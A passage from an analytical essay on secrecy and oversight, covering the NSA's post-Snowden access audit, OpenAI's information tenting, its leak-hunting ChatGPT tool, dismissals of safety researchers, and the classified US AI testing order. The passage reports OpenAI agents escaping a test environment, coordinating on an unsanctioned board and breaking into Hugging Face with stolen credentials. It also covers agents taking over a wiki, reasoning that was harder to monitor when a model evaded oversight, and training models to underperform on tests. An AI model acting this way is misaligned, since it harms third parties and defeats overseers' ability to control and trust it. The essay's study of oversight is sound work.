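Two readers of the first post raised other difficulties. One thought leaks would become rarer but larger, because each remaining administrator would control more. The other described a client whose skilled employee had planted a backdoor in a system while a colleague watched, and concluded that the watcher has to be the more competent of the two. Both commenters were anonymous and nobody can check their stories, but their points are plausible. A third reader was more optimistic, citing a test in which engineers described a network of 42 workstations and seven routers in under three pages, and software turned the description into about two hundred pages of settings.

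### An agency that could not count its insiders

Congress later asked the Defense Department's inspector general to check whether the NSA had fixed the weaknesses that Snowden exploited. The NSA had drawn up 40 security measures and reported in June 2015 that 34 were complete. The inspector general's auditors examined seven of the riskiest at four sites and published their results in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016).

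| Security measure | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Design a new system of access levels for administrators | Done |
| Count the administrators and remove access from people who don't need it | Done |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done, with unlocked server racks at three of the four sites |
| Require a two-stage login for administrators | Partly done, but missing for some of the riskiest users |
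| Monitor privileged users with automated technology | Not done effectively |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done effectively |
| Reduce the number of data transfer agents | Not done effectively |

Before Snowden's leaks, the NSA did not know how many privileged users or data transfer agents it had. Privileged users have more access than ordinary work requires, and data transfer agents are allowed to move files on and off the systems with removable media such as USB drives. Officials said they had tracked privileged users in a spreadsheet they no longer had. The list of data transfer agents had become corrupted in the months before the leaks.

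In the summer of 2013 the NSA took away many users' privileges and made them apply by email to get them back. This gave the agency its first reliable baseline for the number of privileged users, but officials compared it with their old, unsupported estimate and reported a reduction. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found that the number of privileged users then rose steadily until at least May 2016. Officials did much the same with data transfer agents in early 2014, and the number of agents grew throughout the following year.

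The public version of the audit doesn't show whether Alexander got his 90% cut, because most of the numbers are blacked out and many privileged users were probably not system administrators. According to FCW's *Watchdog*, a news report on the audit, the NSA did reduce its administrators, but the audit gives no public figure for the reduction. The audit is therefore weak evidence that automation failed, but much better evidence that the agency could not have known how far it had succeeded.

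The NSA told the auditors that it had acted quickly because the danger was urgent, that its needs changed daily with world events, and that policy had moved from the "need to know" towards a "need to share" among intelligence agencies. These are reasonable excuses for a rising number, but not for reporting a reduction that nobody could verify. They also support Schneier's second point, because people probably asked for their access back when they could not work without it.

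A ruler who cuts his staff after a leak may make the same mistake. Unless he has an accurate list of who can see what, he may dismiss many people and still leave the riskiest access open. He also won't know how many of the people he dismissed could have noticed a fault.

### Whether AI removes the need for so many trusted people

In 2013 Schneier asked, rhetorically, whether any administrator believed that a machine could do 90% of the job. The idea is more plausible now that AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Older automation could follow a script, but people had to write the script and handle anything unexpected. AI agents can do much of that too. A large agency would still want people to decide what the AI may do, enter the machine rooms and restore the systems if the AI failed. It might need dozens of them rather than thousands, in which case AI has removed most of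 the limit Schneier described.

However, an AI administrator needs the same access as Snowden had, so it becomes a trusted insider itself. If it is misaligned, it can read, alter or delete almost anything. A cautious ruler could use many copies and give each one access to a single compartment. That would limit the damage any one copy could do, but no copy could see the whole system. The NSA misunderstood its own alert list because nobody there saw the whole system either.

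The ruler would also lose some potential critics, though their value is easy to exaggerate. Nothing in the court filings suggests that system administrators helped discover the problem with the alert list. They kept computers running, and few would have had reason to read a report to a court. Snowden was unusual in understanding what he saw and objecting to it, but an agency with 1,000 administrators is more likely to employ someone like him than one with 50.

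AI could also have prevented the NSA's mistake. No person understood the whole system, but an AI could have read the court's order, the software and the draft report in an afternoon, and pointed out that they were inconsistent. A ruler could get the same kind of check without telling any more people his secrets, but he would have to give the AI access to all three, and somebody would have to ask it to compare them. If its instructions had defined "archived data" as only the searchable database, the AI might well have repeated the staff's mistake.

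### How outsiders got in

Courts, inspectors general and leaks all let more people learn the NSA's secrets. In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed part of Bush's programme, and he publicly acknowledged it. The government put some of the programme's activities under court orders by early 2007, and in 2008 Congress ordered the inspectors general to investigate. The newspaper later sued for their longer, classified report and obtained a partly declassified version, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *DOJ OIG Announces the Release of a Partially Declassified Version*. The public could not read Walton's order until 2013, after Snowden's leaks. Government Executive's *NSA Still Vulnerable to Insider Threats, Watchdog Found* reports that the 2016 audit also became public through a freedom of information request.

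This record is hopeful because people who discovered problems could usually make the government respond. Comey and his colleagues could threaten to resign without fearing arrest. The NSA obeyed when Walton forbade it to search its own records.

But it was slow, and it depended partly on luck, since Yoo's errors might have stood for longer if he had not left his job. Officials who ran the programme briefed members of Congress 17 times before the *New York Times* story, and Hayden told the inspectors general that nobody in his briefings suggested stopping it. Nancy Pelosi, one of the members present, later said she had made her disagreement clear at a meeting in March 2004. Even on her account, a few informed politicians did not stop a programme they could not discuss in public.

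The leaks also did harm. Snowden took far more than he needed to expose the collection of phone records, and a government has good reason to stop people from taking 1.5 million documents. But the same controls would also have stopped him from revealing a programme whose flaws only a secret court and a few officials had been able to discuss until then.

The president with the loyalty-scoring system may have none of these protections. Judges he appoints are unlikely to forbid him to use his own data, and an inspector general who reports to him can investigate only what he allows. That leaves leaks, and the foreign newspaper's description of his scoring method may be the only outside scrutiny the system ever gets.

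## OpenAI's internal secrecy and its search for leakers

OpenAI is a useful case because it builds some of the world's most capable AI and has good reasons to fear leaks, and because the people it dismisses can publish their side of the story. But its employees have more choices than an official who serves the president with the loyalty-scoring system. An employee who sees something wrong with the AI can resign, sue or speak to a newspaper, and the company cannot imprison her. OpenAI's history therefore offers little evidence about what terror does to people who notice faults.

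### Information tenting

In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had introduced "information tenting", which is much like dividing a secret project into compartments. Staff could see a project's code and data only if the company had cleared them for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that people developing o1, a reasoning model codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with others who had clearance. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* describes this restriction as applying even in shared parts of the office.

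One person told the newspaper that "you either had everything or nothing", but that OpenAI later adjusted the system to give more people access to the projects they needed without giving them access to others. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) adds that tenting had made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development.

The adjustment probably helped anyone looking for faults, because the company could let a safety researcher into one tent without trusting her with all of them. It also left fewer people with a view of the whole, the same problem the NSA had with its alert list. How much either effect matters depends on who had access. It is not publicly known how many people were cleared for o1, or how many of them worked on safety.

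OpenAI gave espionage as its main reason for tightening security. American officials warned technology companies in 2024 that China and other adversaries were trying harder to get their data. OpenAI began the changes that year and sped them up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models by distillation, or training one AI on another's answers. *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, an extract published by OODA Loop, quotes a person close to OpenAI's security team who said the episode made the company "much more rigorous". DeepSeek did not comment, and OpenAI said the changes were part of a wider investment in security, not a response to one incident.

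Tenting does little to prevent distillation, because the copier needs only the answers a model gives its users, but it protects much better against someone who gets inside the company. In 2023 a hacker broke into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed new technology and stole details of its AI designs. The company told its employees and board but not the public or the FBI, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*. If staff had discussed those designs only inside tents, the hacker would have found less. More recently, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

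Some of OpenAI's other precautions make theft harder without reducing the number of employees who understand the AI. The company installed fingerprint scanners, kept some technology on offline computers, and blocked outside connections unless somebody had approved them. A company or government worried about spies could do much to protect its AI with such measures before it had to withhold information from its own researchers.

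### A version of ChatGPT that looks for leakers

In February 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's security staff were using a special version of ChatGPT to find the sources of leaks. The report relied on one unnamed person. From the summaries in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* and Palazzolo, in *Source*, the search seems to work like this:

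1. A news article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, and the security team gives the text to the tool.
2. The tool searches company documents, emails and messages on Slack, the staff chat system, for the published information.
3. It lists the files and channels that contain the information and shows who had access to them.
4. It suggests possible sources of the leak.

It is unclear whether the tool has caught anyone, what makes this version of ChatGPT special, how often its suggestions are wrong, or what investigators do with them. OpenAI engineers have described an internal AI agent that answers questions using Slack messages and company documents, and The Decoder suggested that the tool might be based on this agent.

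In an invented example, a news story contains three secrets, each recorded in a different file. The search tool finds that 300 employees opened the first file, 120 the second and 60 the third, and that 12 people opened all three. If one of the 12 is the leaker, the other 11 are innocent, and if three people each leaked one secret, all 12 may be innocent. The 12 will probably include people who work across several projects, such as a safety researcher comparing a model's test results with what the company has promised. An engineer who works in only one tent will seldom appear. Tents also shorten the lists of readers, which makes the search easier and gives a company that hunts for leakers another reason to use them.

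The search matters here because it could let an AI model influence who remains to evaluate it. If the tool runs on a model that the safety researchers are testing, a fault in that model could affect which of them security staff investigate. Nobody has shown that this has happened at OpenAI. It could happen without a plot by the AI, since a model might have learned from old news stories that safety staff talk to reporters, and rank them first.

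People can check some of the tool's work by hand, for example by looking for an employee's name in an access log. They are less likely to notice omissions, such as a channel the tool didn't search or a reader it didn't list. Investigators could protect themselves fairly easily by checking the raw logs and using a different model from the one the suspects evaluate. This kind of search is still very different from the staff profiling in some forecasts, because it starts from an actual leak.

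### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI fired people for alleged leaks well before it had such a tool. In April 2024 The Information reported that the company had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for leaking confidential information. Aschenbrenner belonged to the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI more capable than people. OpenAI had investigated internally, but Silicon UK said it was unclear what information the two men were accused of leaking.

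*OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal. According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI did not respond to a memo criticising its security. After a serious security incident, he shared the memo with the board, and OpenAI reprimanded him for it. He said the company then looked for a reason to dismiss him and settled on a leak that contained only information that was already public. He also said OpenAI had told him explicitly that he would have kept his job if he had not sent the memo.

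OpenAI's spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the *New York Times* that the dismissal had nothing to do with the memo. Company politics may also have played a part. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who was involved in the failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. Aschenbrenner says he refused to sign the staff letter telling the board to resign. Outsiders cannot tell which of these reasons mattered most.

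Aschenbrenner did not oppose secrecy. His memo warned that Chinese intelligence might be able to get into OpenAI's systems, and a year later the company was spending heavily to prevent that. If his account is right, OpenAI removed him because of how he reported a real weakness. The weakness was in the company's defences, not in the behaviour of its AI, so the case is evidence about what happens to people who give warnings, but not about misalignment going unnoticed.

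### Three more dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three more researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", in a statement quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The three replied with an open letter to the company's safety committees and gave further details on social media.

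| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher reports being given | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Whether people can monitor a model's reasoning | How he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Tests for misalignment, and talks with other companies about monitoring | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He never shared company secrets |
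| Wang | Co-leading the programme that argues whether a system is safe | Opening an executive's email | The access was left over from recruiting work, and she reported the mistake within minutes |

OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Korbak said he had received nothing in writing. The company had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026) takes these details from a letter in which twenty Democratic members of Congress asked Altman to explain the dismissals. It is not publicly known whether the ChatGPT search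 contributed to the dismissals.

Neither side has published enough to settle the matter. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. A spy would also want this information. Disappearing messages make it hard to prove that a conversation was innocent, but they are also an ordinary precaution for people who discuss security.

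Whoever is right, OpenAI lost people who understood its AI unusually well. Korbak had helped to find out why the chain of thought of its Astra models had become harder to monitor. A chain of thought is the reasoning that many AI models write out before they answer, which people can read for signs of misbehaviour. The Next Web (2026) reported that Astra's was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. Korbak and Balesni had also helped investigate OpenAI's worst AI incident. The company can hire other researchers, but they will need time to learn what these two knew.

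Before the dismissals, The Information published a leak that Astra's new design might make the model harder to monitor. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the company cared deeply about monitoring and would say more about the design later (Fortune, 2026). The leak let outside experts join the argument about whether the model could be monitored. However, safety researchers can also have good reasons to dislike leaks. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source and wrote that the leak had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such designs.

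They also warned that the dismissals were frightening their former colleagues. The three have a stake in the dispute, and in a memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Still, the warning is believable, because people who don't know what is forbidden will also avoid things that are allowed. The young physicists of Novosibirsk had the same problem when the FSB told them to work well and do nothing bad. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how its staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, and a clear written rule would take little effort.

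Such complaints predate tenting. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI before writing his forecasts, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on AGI's risks. The fear has not silenced everyone. 394 OpenAI employees signed the July 2026 petition asking for help to slow AI development, though they did so before the latest dismissals.

### Automation without any fear of leaks

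The number of people who understand an AI company's systems can also fall because the company no longer needs them to do the work. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, stated in an October 2026 securities filing, as Infobae reported, that its AI, Claude, had written over 90% of its code contributions in September. Each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, and engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work instead of writing it line by line.

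That leaves little time to understand each line. Suppose an engineer in 2024 contributed 100 lines in a 400-minute working day, or one every four minutes. At 45 times that rate, she contributes 4,500 lines and has about five seconds to read each. In practice she will read some carefully and trust the rest. The increase in code probably overstates the increase in useful work, since Anthropic's staff had reported an average productivity gain of only four times from an earlier model (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). Even so, a reviewer usually knows code less well than the person who wrote it.

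Research has changed faster than coding this year. When *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) surveyed the field in January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, already said AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. In a September post, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so it depends partly on Claude to measure Claude's role.

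The number of people who understand an AI system shrinks if fewer engineers know what its files do, even if they can all still open every file and no one is suspected of betrayal. Anthropic's figures do not show that it employs fewer people, and it could use the time Claude saves to have more employees study Claude. Whether companies do so will depend on how they weigh safety against speed.

Automation also helps a company keep secrets, because compartments are much easier to impose on AI agents than on people. Tenting slowed OpenAI down because its researchers needed to talk to one another, and a company in a race has a strong incentive to relax a rule like that. Altman has set a goal of a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. If OpenAI gets there, it will have much less commercial reason to relax tenting.

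### What the law protects

California has the most relevant law for staff who report dangers, SB 53, which its governor signed in September 2025. It protects employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents at the largest AI developers. Those developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and update them monthly on how the company is handling their reports.

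An engineer who works on something else and happens to find a fault isn't covered by that definition, and would have to rely on California's general protection for whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, said in a comment quoted by Nolan that California law protects employees from being fired for disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not for disclosures to the press or private groups. The three researchers therefore probably can't claim whistleblower protection for anything they told an outside safety organisation.

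Bullock thought the law probably shouldn't protect such disclosures. A company could hardly keep any secrets if its staff were free to pass them to any private group they trusted. But a state official may not understand a technical warning, and a report inside the company may go to the very executives who have ignored the problem. A reasonable compromise would be to protect disclosures to a short list of approved evaluators who must keep trade secrets confidential. Employees would then also not have to guess which outsiders they may talk to.

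No such law helps an employee if tenting keeps her from seeing the test results that would reveal the fault. Regulators then have to rely on what the company tells them, and Kwon and Casper found several ways for internal deployment to escape regulators' notice.

SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a company must publish a safety report when it releases a model but not when it uses one only internally. The largest developers must send the state a confidential summary every three months of the catastrophic risks that internal use might pose, and must review their assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. The law does not define "extensively". The state receives the summaries without the underlying test data and has no independent means of checking them.

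The company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to report. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it a little every day and connects it to new tools. By March the system may be able to do far more, although no single change was large enough to report.

New York's similar law, unlike California's, requires developers to register with the state, but it does not protect whistleblowers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to manage the risks while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. So far, verification is the weaker part of the law.

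Charnock and colleagues proposed that companies disclose roughly how many employees have access to their internal models, how senior they are and what limits apply to them. A regulator who received this information every three months could see whether the group with access was shrinking without learning anything about the models. This would be an easy first step, though it would not measure how many of those employees understood what they saw.

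### Whether tenting has hidden a fault

OpenAI's most serious known AI failure happened in July 2026, when a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment. To get information they needed for a task, the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

Two employees had told executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a *New York Times* report that the members of Congress cited in their letter to Altman. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, people inside the circle noticed and reported the weakness, and the executives chose not to act. Tenting did not prevent the warning, though a larger circle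 might have made it harder to ignore.

OpenAI later ran new monitors on a replay of the incident, and they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests that automated monitoring can help detect such failures, although the engineers who built the monitors knew by then what kind of failure to look for. In another case, somebody at OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had taken over a German wiki site, but the company didn't tell the public until independent researchers revealed the takeover.

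OpenAI has become more secretive towards its own staff since 2024, but no public evidence yet links tenting to a missed fault in its AI. The strongest evidence of harm is the loss of several people who knew its systems well, and the company may also have made others more cautious. Outsiders would find it hard to trace a missed fault to a tent, because they would have to learn that one team had seen a model behave oddly, that another could have explained why, and that an access rule had kept the two apart. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI can find that out, which is one reason it matters that the company has begun to admit outside evaluators.

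## The classified US process for testing advanced AI

A government can test AI models itself instead of relying on what companies say about them. In the United States, a small unit of the Commerce Department tested models and published some of its results. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a classified process for testing how well AI models can attack and defend computers. Officials then reportedly told the unit to stop publishing, and the White House has refused to release the rules of the new process.

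### What the order set up

The order's full text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, 60 days to set up the process. They had to develop a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, for AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to choose a threshold at which a model would count as a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the order, a model should go through the process roughly like this:

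1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a covered frontier model.
2. Officials test the model's cyber abilities and compare the results with the threshold.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

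The NSA's director has the decisive role, but the order's wording leaves unclear what he decides. One sentence covers the benchmark, the threshold and the sharing of assessments with developers and researchers. The next assigns "such a determination" to the director, in consultation with other officials. He might set the threshold, decide which models reach it, or do both. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, read the passage as letting the director decide when to share the assessments. The officials he must consult all work for the executive branch, and the order names no outside reviewer.

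To guard against leaks, the order also requires confidentiality, nondisclosure and "insider-risk" protection when the government has access to a model, so agencies will presumably limit which of their own staff can use it. Many of the secrets here belong to the companies, and few of them would hand over an unreleased model without these protections.

### The unit that stopped publishing

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had been taking on more work before the order. In May 2026 the department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The centre had also published two evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in September 2025 and May 2026.

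On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much of the work the public should see.

Budd, a member of the president's own party, objected to the halt in a letter of 26 June to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) accepted much of the case for secrecy. He praised the NSA's expertise and warned that adversaries might steal American technology or corrupt the data that AI learns from. But he argued that published findings help later researchers, and that the centre's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe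 Chinese models. He asked the administration to let the centre keep publishing "to the extent possible", a modest request that would still allow officials to withhold dangerous details.

The pause was still in place in November, when an Associated Press story, carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described a tiny division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The division had by then become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), another version of the story, reports that a White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. The request matters because the centre is supposed to be independent within the Commerce Department. An evaluator who answers to the president's staff may hesitate to write down a result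 that the president would dislike, and if the centre publishes nothing, nobody outside would notice.

### The lawsuit over the framework

The order requires secrecy for the benchmark but not for the framework. On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished but would not describe it, saying that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. The next day White House staff went through the framework with several technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Forlini, 2026, in *Fortune*). Only companies in the process would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), so other researchers and America's allies would have to guess.

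Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes authoritarian government, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms on which companies take part and the legal authority for it all. The complaint stresses that the request does not cover the classified tests or the threshold. Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reports that, a week after the suit, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked Trump to publish the framework.

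The government did hand over some material in September. Protect Democracy gave 132 pages of it to the AI critic Gary Marcus, who described the framework as only "very partly" revealed (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in response.

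Protect Democracy posted the refusal letter and its index, which describes each withheld record without revealing its contents. The figures below come from an account of the index by the news site Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

| Withheld material | Records | Pages | Government's grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 1 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileged advice or deliberation |
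| A draft executive order of 24 May 2026, which the government cites on legal authority | 1 | 7 | Privileged advice or deliberation |
| Messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 28 | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |
| Total | 30 | 60 | |

The counts match the totals in the letter. The index lists one page under two entries, but the total is 60 if that page counts once.

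The national security claim is hard to reconcile with the official's description of the framework in August as unclassified, because that exemption applies to properly classified records. The government may have classified the framework afterward, or the official may have spoken carelessly. Either way, it seems unlikely that every sentence of a seven-page procedure would endanger the country if released, especially since several companies have already seen it. Officials could black out the sensitive passages, but they told Protect Democracy that they could not reasonably separate any part for release. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in the case documents it reviewed in early November.

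The index does show that the government was clearing trusted partners by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the finished framework. Officials were therefore deciding who would get early access to a powerful model before they had finished writing the rules for those decisions. The public still doesn't know which models the framework covers, or whether a participating company may also share its models with foreign governments, a question Conner (2026) raised in October in *The Many Open Questions*.

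### Reasons to keep the tests secret

The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark, but there are good ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that agencies are to assess how AI models might serve both defensive and offensive cyber operations. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital repair it or help a criminal break in. If the government published a ranking, attackers would learn which company's model to misuse or steal. The tests might also include software flaws that nobody has repaired yet.

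Secrecy also makes the tests harder to game. Suppose a model counts as covered if it completes at least 60 of 100 tasks. If a developer knew the tasks and the threshold, and had a model that could complete 65, it could train the model to fail six of those so that it scored 59 and avoided the government's review. Another developer might train a model on the answers to win a reputation for strong cyber defence. In both cases the score would no longer measure what the model can do. Secret tasks prevent this, although a developer could still estimate the threshold by submitting many models and learning whether each one is covered.

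These are strong reasons to hide the tasks and some of the detailed results, but much weaker reasons to hide how many attempts a model gets at each task, what kinds of skill the tests cover, or how officials choose trusted partners. An exam board can publish its syllabus and marking rules while keeping its questions secret. The results also become less sensitive after a model's release, because attackers can then try the model themselves.

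### Who would catch a mistake in the tests

Competent testers can still underestimate a model if they give it too few attempts. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 2% of its attempts. Officials who give it one attempt will almost always record a failure, but an attacker who runs it 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. Anyone reading a published evaluation could ask how many attempts the testers allowed. In a classified process, only people with clearance can ask, and it may be nobody's job to do so.

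Mingyan Liu criticizes the order in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Liu reads it as letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside experts able to catch errors. The criticism is slightly overstated, because the order's wording is ambiguous and the director has to consult other officials, some of whose staff know a great deal about AI. But consulting them is a weak check when none of them is assigned to look for mistakes. A director who has set a threshold also has a reason to defend it if a model just below it turns out to be dangerous.

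Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres, which work for government agencies under long-term agreements, as assessors. Liu names units of MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure facilities, technical staff and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements restrict outside work, so the centres don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud computing services. Liu concedes that an extra assessor would take time and money, but thinks this would be manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts.

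This is a good proposal for a government afraid of leaks, because it adds expert critics without giving secrets to people who have never handled any. But the centres would be more independent of the AI companies than of the government. They depend on defence contracts, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a centre that embarrassed the NSA's director might worry about its next contract. Such a centre could still be useful, as Patrick Philbin was when he found the problems in John Yoo's legal advice, although both men worked for the Justice Department. The proposal would be stronger if the centres could design some of their own tests and send written disagreements to the congressional intelligence committees, which can read classified material.

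Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the testing centre, to publish the qualifications for becoming a trusted partner. That should be easier to accept, since a list of qualifications need not reveal any test or any company's customers. A hospital or software firm that the government had turned down could then check whether officials had followed their own rules.

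### How voluntary the process is

Trump's order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit for releasing an AI model, but the government can put pressure on developers in other ways. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive under its export-control powers. Within ninety minutes, Anthropic had suspended public access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide. According to Protect Democracy, no one had used that authority to control access to an AI model before. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, so Anthropic presumably shut everyone out because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign.

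The department lifted the controls on 30 June. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models, and Mythos 5 was to go only to approved American organisations. Meanwhile, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, confirmed it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organisations.

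After watching this, most developers would probably volunteer. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". That goes a little too far, because a company can still refuse and go to court. Just Security argues that judges would immediately block a compulsory permit system that had no plausible basis in law. But even a quick lawsuit takes far longer than ninety minutes, and a company that would lose its customers in the meantime may prefer to cooperate.

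The dispute over Fable 5 also showed that outsiders can challenge the government's judgement of a model when they know what it is based on. Anthropic argued that other models already on the market could do what had alarmed officials, and that cybersecurity defenders routinely did such things. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. They knew what Fable 5 had done, so they could compare it with other models. They could not have made that comparison if officials had instead cited a secret score on a secret test.

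### What the tests don't measure

The argument about leaks concerns misalignment, but the classified benchmark should show whether a model can break into a computer, not whether it would do so without being asked. The loyalty-scoring system in the hypothetical one-party state would probably fall far below the threshold, because treating complaints as treason takes no hacking skill.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, an attack that involved both ability and misalignment. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the two groups worked from about 1,300 transcripts and found that some 1,200 agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 took part in the attack. They published their analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. A cyber benchmark could have shown beforehand that the models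 were capable of such an attack, but people had to read what the agents had written to find out why they attacked without permission.

Protect Democracy complained that independent evaluators cannot know whether the government's framework tests for this kind of failure. They may wrongly assume that the government is looking for it, or waste time repeating tests the government already does. Secrecy can therefore weaken the search for misalignment even though the order doesn't stop any researcher from working on it.

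Companies still test their own models, and outside researchers still test many of the same ones, in a few cases from inside the companies. Nothing in the order's text stops a developer from letting other people examine a model during the government's 30 days, though Protect Democracy describes that period as exclusive. So far, the secrecy has reduced the number of people who can check the government's tests much more than the number who can study the models. There is no public evidence that the classified process has missed a dangerous model, but the process is only a few months old, and a miss might well be secret too.

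### Steps that would bring the case closer to the argument

The government would have to go considerably further to create the situation that the argument fears. Four steps would matter most:

1. It makes the process compulsory, so that no developer can release a powerful model without passing the classified tests.
2. It classifies tests for misalignment as well. A researcher who found that a model deceived its testers could then not warn colleagues at other companies.
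3. It stops developers from showing covered models to outside evaluators, or from publishing what their own staff find.
4. It removes government testers whom it suspects of leaking and gives their work to AI, perhaps to the models under test.

The first step would do little harm by itself. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* supports the benchmark as a basis for a compulsory system, and compulsory tests with published results would give the public more information than it has today. Compulsory tests would be dangerous mainly in combination with the second and third steps, because a single group of officials could then approve a misaligned model and nobody else could show that they were wrong.

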